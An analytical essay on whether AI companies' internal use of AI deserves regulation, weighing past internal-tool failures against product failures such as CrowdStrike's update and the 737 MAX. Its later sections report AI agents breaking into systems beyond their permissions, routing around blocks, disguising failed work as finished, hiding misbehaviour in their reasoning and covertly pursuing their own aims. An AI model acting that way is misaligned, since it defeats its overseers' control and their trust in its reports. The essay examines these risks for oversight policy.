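The case for regulating how AI companies use their own AI depends on the idea that they could repeat mistakes that banks, cloud companies and governments made with simpler tools. Those older cases have a lot in common, but some products that outsiders had certified caused larger losses than these internal tools did. AI agents also differ from spreadsheets, which partly strengthens the comparison and partly weakens it.

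### Five possible causes

The table compares nine cases on five possible causes. A warning is "without an owner" when the people it reaches aren't responsible for acting on it.

| Case | No outside user to report faults | No formal approval before use | High permissions | Error that stays silent | Warning without an owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's risk spreadsheet | Present | Absent: reviewers approved it | Absent: it only produced figures | Present | Partly: reviewers listed problems but allowed its use |
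| Knight's router | Present | Present | Present | Absent: staff saw the positions grow | Present |
| Amazon S3 | Present | Unclear | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Atlassian's script | Present | Absent: it passed three checks | Present | Absent: a customer complained within minutes | Absent |
| Google Cloud and UniSuper | Present | Unclear | Present | Present | Absent |
| Missing Covid-19 cases | Present | Unclear | Absent | Present | Partly: officials already planned to replace the system |
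| Afghan data leak | Present | Partly: staff missed a required check | Absent | Present | Partly: the same scheme had leaked data before |
| OpenAI's hacking test | Present | Unclear | Partly: agents broke into systems they were not given | Partly: staff missed the break-in for a week | Present |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Present | Unclear | Partly: agents had internet access by mistake | Present | Absent |

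Every case has the first cause because all nine involve internal tools, which by definition have no outside users. The first cause therefore can't explain why these tools failed and other internal tools didn't. Outsiders sometimes noticed the damage anyway. S3's customers, for example, could see at once that their files were unavailable.

Each case involved, at least in part, high permissions or an error that went unnoticed. High permissions let a fault do a lot of damage quickly, as at Knight Capital, while a slower fault can do damage for months if nobody notices it, as at JPMorgan. The UniSuper deletion involved both, as did the two AI incidents to some extent.

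Missing approval explains less than one might expect. Approval was clearly missing only at Knight, while JPMorgan and Atlassian both had approvals that failed. In five cases, the organisations haven't said who, if anyone, approved the tool or the test.

However, nine failures can't show which causes matter most. Cloud engineers run scripts with high permissions every day, usually without an accident. To find out how much high permissions or silent errors raise the risk, someone would have to count how often they occur in tools that never failed.

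### Which causes come from being internal

Of the features these cases share, only the lack of outside users follows directly from a tool being internal. Maintenance tools often have high permissions because engineers use them to repair live systems, but security software and aircraft controls need them too. Whether an error goes unnoticed depends mostly on the task. A wrong estimate of risk looks much like a right one, whether the bank wrote the software or bought it. Failing to assign someone to act on warnings is a management problem that any organisation can have.

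Formal approval is probably more common for products than for internal tools, since customers and regulators often demand it. But approval may involve very little checking. *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* (King) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) analysed more than a million changes that financial firms made to their live systems in 2019. Many firms had boards to approve such changes. HSF Kramer (2021) reports that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes in the review, and that some had never rejected one.

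Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident, so the boards were missing some bad ones, even if their high approval rate partly reflects good preparation by staff. The FCA suggested that the boards worked more like "flight control" than like quality checkers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. The FCA also found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes. This is some evidence that better checking helps, although well-governed firms may also have better engineers.

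### CrowdStrike's update

CrowdStrike, the security company that OpenAI hired after the Hugging Face break-in, sells a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024, the company released an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. About a quarter of them were disrupted, losing an average of $43.6 million each, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

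This estimate is rough because Parametrix, an insurer, produced it within days, and it leaves out smaller companies and public bodies. Still, it is 36 times the $150 million that a startup estimated S&P 500 companies lost in the S3 outage.

CrowdStrike's product consists of a program and small files that tell it what to look for. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition of one type of file listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nothing went wrong for months, because the test files and the first real ones accepted any value for the missing input. The new file on 19 July required a particular value, so the program tried to read a 21st input that didn't exist, and the computer crashed.

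The program had received plenty of scrutiny, including stress tests and Microsoft's certification. The new file received much less:

- An automatic validator checked it, but the validator also assumed that there would be 21 inputs.
- Nobody ran it in the real program before release. CrowdStrike relied on its earlier tests, the validator and the success of previous files.
- CrowdStrike sent it to customers without trying it on a small group first, and customers had no way to delay it.

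CrowdStrike treated the files as "configuration data", not code, which helps explain why it checked them less. But a file that can crash a computer can do as much harm as faulty code.

CrowdStrike's millions of users found the fault immediately, but this did not help much because the computers had already crashed. Users help much more when damage builds up slowly or when a company releases an update to a few of them first. CrowdStrike has since added staged releases, given customers more control over updates and hired two outside companies to review the program.

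### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not recover.

In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the crisis would cost it $18.6 billion (*Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997*, Los Angeles Times, 2020). That figure did not include lawsuits by victims' families, CBS News noted. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of conspiring to deceive regulators. *Boeing won't face a criminal conspiracy charge* (Yamat and Stengle, 2025) reports that the company avoided a trial through a deal that included another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending.

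The plane had far more formal scrutiny than any of the nine internal tools, but much of it was not independent. The FAA let some Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. In several cases, these employees failed to tell the FAA about possible safety problems, according to a congressional summary, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, although federal guidelines assume pilots respond within four.

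*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) calls the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Both views could be right, as the report points out, because the rules may have been too weak.

Most pilots did not know MCAS existed, so they were poorly placed to report the fault. The day before the first crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same plane. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to turn off the system that was moving the nose. The captain recorded the warning messages but not the solution, so the next crew did not have it.

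MCAS also escaped some scrutiny because of how Boeing classified it. Good Morning America quotes the committee's earlier finding that Boeing had not treated MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have led the FAA to examine it more closely. CrowdStrike's "configuration data" label and the "internal use" flag that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for its contractors likewise reduced the checking without reducing the harm a mistake could do.

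The losses in these two cases were large partly because many people used the products, whereas the blank field in Google's tool affected one customer, so the cases don't show that products are more dangerous than internal tools. But they do make it hard to argue that internal tools generally do more damage. Investigators have not clearly traced a loss of $5 billion to an internal tool. JPMorgan lost more than that, but its spreadsheet explains only part of the loss.

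### What the loss data leave out

The closest thing to a comparison of internal and external systems comes from the European Union, where financial firms must report major computer incidents. They reported 3,383 in 2025, or 0.18 per firm, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Almost a third originated with third parties, such as software suppliers, other financial firms and payment networks. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption to clients and transactions.

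The other two-thirds presumably include faults in banking apps that firms built for their customers, which are products rather than internal tools. A bank can also buy software and use it only internally. The figure therefore doesn't show that firms' own systems cause twice as many incidents as bought ones. The report only partly covers who built the systems involved, and it doesn't cover who used them.

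The data also omit the number of systems that could have failed, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Suppose a bank runs 400 systems it built and 100 it bought, and in one year the built systems cause 20 incidents and the bought ones cause 10. The built systems caused twice as many incidents, but only 5 per 100 systems, compared with 10 per 100 for the bought ones.

The European Supervisory Authorities warn that a count of incidents does not measure risk. One supplier's failure can lead to dozens of reports, because every affected firm has to file its own. The count also leaves out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified, because no final report had arrived in time.

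The FCA's review is more useful because it includes the total number of changes, which makes it possible to calculate an incident rate. The firms made roughly a million changes, which led to over 13,767 incidents, or about 1.4 for every 100 changes, and 14% of those incidents affected customers. Changes caused only 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the high-severity ones, so failed changes seem to do more damage than most other faults. However, the published figures combine changes to customers' apps with changes to tools that only staff use.

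Other datasets divide losses differently. ORX, an association of banks that pool their loss records, compares 79 institutions by business line and type of event. Zhao, El-Jahel and Margaritis's *Operational risk patterns in New Zealand banking* covers more than 5,000 incidents at one bank between 2007 and 2023 and finds that human factors accounted for over half. That finding is relevant to mistyped commands and skipped checks, but it doesn't show whether the mistakes involved internal tools or products.

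Famous failures can't fill this gap. Suppose internal tools and products each have 100 failures, of which 90 cost $1 million, nine cost $10 million and one costs $500 million. The average loss is $6.8 million in both groups. If the public heard about every product failure, because customers complain, but only about internal failures that cost more than $100 million, it would know of one internal failure, the $500 million one. Internal failures would then wrongly appear to be a hundred times rarer than product failures and, on average, about 74 times as costly.

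A fair study would probably have to use companies' own records, such as banks' model inventories. Until someone does one, the claim that internal tools do worse than products is untested.

### Why AI may be riskier than older tools

An ordinary tool repeats the same mistake until someone fixes it, but an AI agent can look for another way to do what it was doing when a fix blocks the first. When OpenAI's staff closed the routes its agents had used to reach the internet, the agents found another route within two days. Closing those routes would probably have ended an incident caused by an ordinary script.

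The scope of a review is also harder to define for AI. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal agent may call other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and launch training runs. Employees can sometimes rewrite the agent's instructions. A bank can list its risk models and review each one, but a list of agents and their connections might be out of date by the end of the day.

Adaptability can also prevent accidents. Atlassian's script would have deleted any site on its list, but a good agent might have asked why the list contained whole sites. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack once it was convinced that the target was real. But most of the OpenAI agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a company would be unwise to rely on its agents' judgement as its main check.

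Agents may also conceal their mistakes. JPMorgan's formula error was hard to see, but nobody had hidden it, and it did not become harder to find when reviewers looked. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to make failed work look finished, and METR found that agents often did this when tasks were hard.

Human staff also hide things. JPMorgan's traders disguised their losses, and no monitor could read their thoughts. Reviewers can read an AI agent's written reasoning, and OpenAI's agents were remarkably open in theirs. This advantage depends on the reasoning staying informative, and it may not last. OpenAI has already found that the reasoning of its newer Astra model reveals less about misbehaviour.

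A third difference is that a model can help build its successor. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of the products that people use. If a model writes training tasks that reward cheating, the next model may learn to cheat and may then write more such tasks. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that covertly pursues its own aims while doing AI research, because it could gain access and resources as the company gives it more work.

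Faults in older tools can also outlast the tools, as UniSuper's end date did. An engineer could search Google's systems for other end dates and delete them, but nobody can find a model's unwanted behaviors that way.

Companies test every new model, and a successor learns from many sources besides its predecessor, so a fault in one model may not carry over to the next. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's break-ins clearly involved a fault inherited from an earlier model. Inherited faults are a plausible danger, but there is much less evidence for them than for agents that cheat or exceed their permissions.

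### Why AI companies may do better

AI companies employ people to work on these risks, whereas Knight Capital did not require a second technician to check an update. Anthropic has staff who assess new models before wide internal use, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders test their monitoring. These measures probably reduce the risk at least somewhat.

JPMorgan's model reviewers and OpenAI's on-call staff both saw signs of trouble and let the work go ahead. Having experts review the work helps only if they can stop it.

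Recent US policy does little to give outsiders that power. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. Görgen writes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority will receive reports or impose penalties under it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor most of their employees' agents, which is far more checking than most of the audited spreadsheets received. They may already have learned the main lesson of the older cases.

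The known incidents, such as OpenAI's hacking test and the Anthropic agent that deleted other people's jobs, tended to happen where monitoring was missing, which weakens this argument. This pattern may reflect a bias, because good monitoring stops incidents before anyone hears about them. If so, the monitoring works, but the gaps in it matter more. Görgen reports that OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC in mid-2026 without the company noticing.

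A company that suffers from its own mistakes has a reason to prevent them. OpenAI had to rebuild systems and delay training after the Hugging Face incident, and it could lose customers after a worse one. Public Health England had a weaker incentive to check its Excel files.

Yet Knight bore nearly all of its own loss and still lacked an automatic stop, so self-interest does not always lead a company to install safeguards. The incentive is even weaker when other people bear most of the harm. Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 billion, of which the company would pay a fifth. A check that prevents it is worth $10 million a year to everyone together but only $2 million to the company. If the check costs $5 million a year, the company loses money by running it. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts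 say* said that what happens inside frontier AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

Finally, internal use can serve as testing. If a new model tends to delete files, it is better for a few thousand employees to find out than for a billion customers. CrowdStrike's update would have done far less damage if the company had tried it on its own computers first. By this argument, some internal accidents are worth accepting because they lead to safer products.

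A staged rollout works best if the first stage is also the one where a fault can do the least harm. Internal use of AI often reverses this order, because employees' agents may have fewer safeguards than a customer's copy and much more access to the company's systems. Patel similarly calls the data centre where a model builds its successor the most dangerous place to use it. A company could keep most of the benefit of internal trials by starting with narrow permissions and full monitoring, then giving the model more access as evidence builds up. Anthropic did something like this when it introduced its Model 2 first in places with better controls.

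### How well each premise holds up

The argument from older tools to AI has several premises, some better supported than others. The claim that internal tools hold privileged positions is separate from the claim that their faults therefore cause larger losses than faults in products.

| Premise | Judgement | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tools get less scrutiny than products | Partly supported | Knight checked customers' orders more than its own; OpenAI protected its product more than its test models | Banks formally review some internal models, and some products get little checking |
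| Faults in internal tools last longer | Partly supported | Errors survive in unreviewed spreadsheets and went unnoticed for months in several cases | No study compares them with faults in products |
| Internal tools often have privileged positions | Supported | Maintenance tools can delete customers' data, and bank managers rely on risk models | Many spreadsheets have little access or influence |
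| Their faults cost more than product faults | Untested | Some internal faults have cost hundreds of millions of dollars | CrowdStrike and Boeing lost or caused more, and no data separate the two groups |
| AI companies' internal models have similar access | Supported | Agents can often use the same tools as the employees who run them | Permissions vary, and companies restrict access to model weights |
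| AI companies' internal models get similarly little scrutiny | Partly supported | OpenAI and Anthropic both left important activities unmonitored | Both also do much more monitoring than the owners of most older tools |

The second premise is weaker than it may look. The CrowdStrike mismatch lasted about five months before it caused a crash, and the FAA certified the 737 MAX 19 months before the first accident. So a fault in a product can last a long time, even with many users, if the conditions that trigger it are rare. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a fault lasts longer when it is silent and nobody independently checks the result.

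The last premise is the hardest to judge for the industry as a whole. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and much of it came out because something went wrong or because they invited outsiders in. Far less is public about internal incidents at Google and Meta, which may have had, found, or disclosed fewer.
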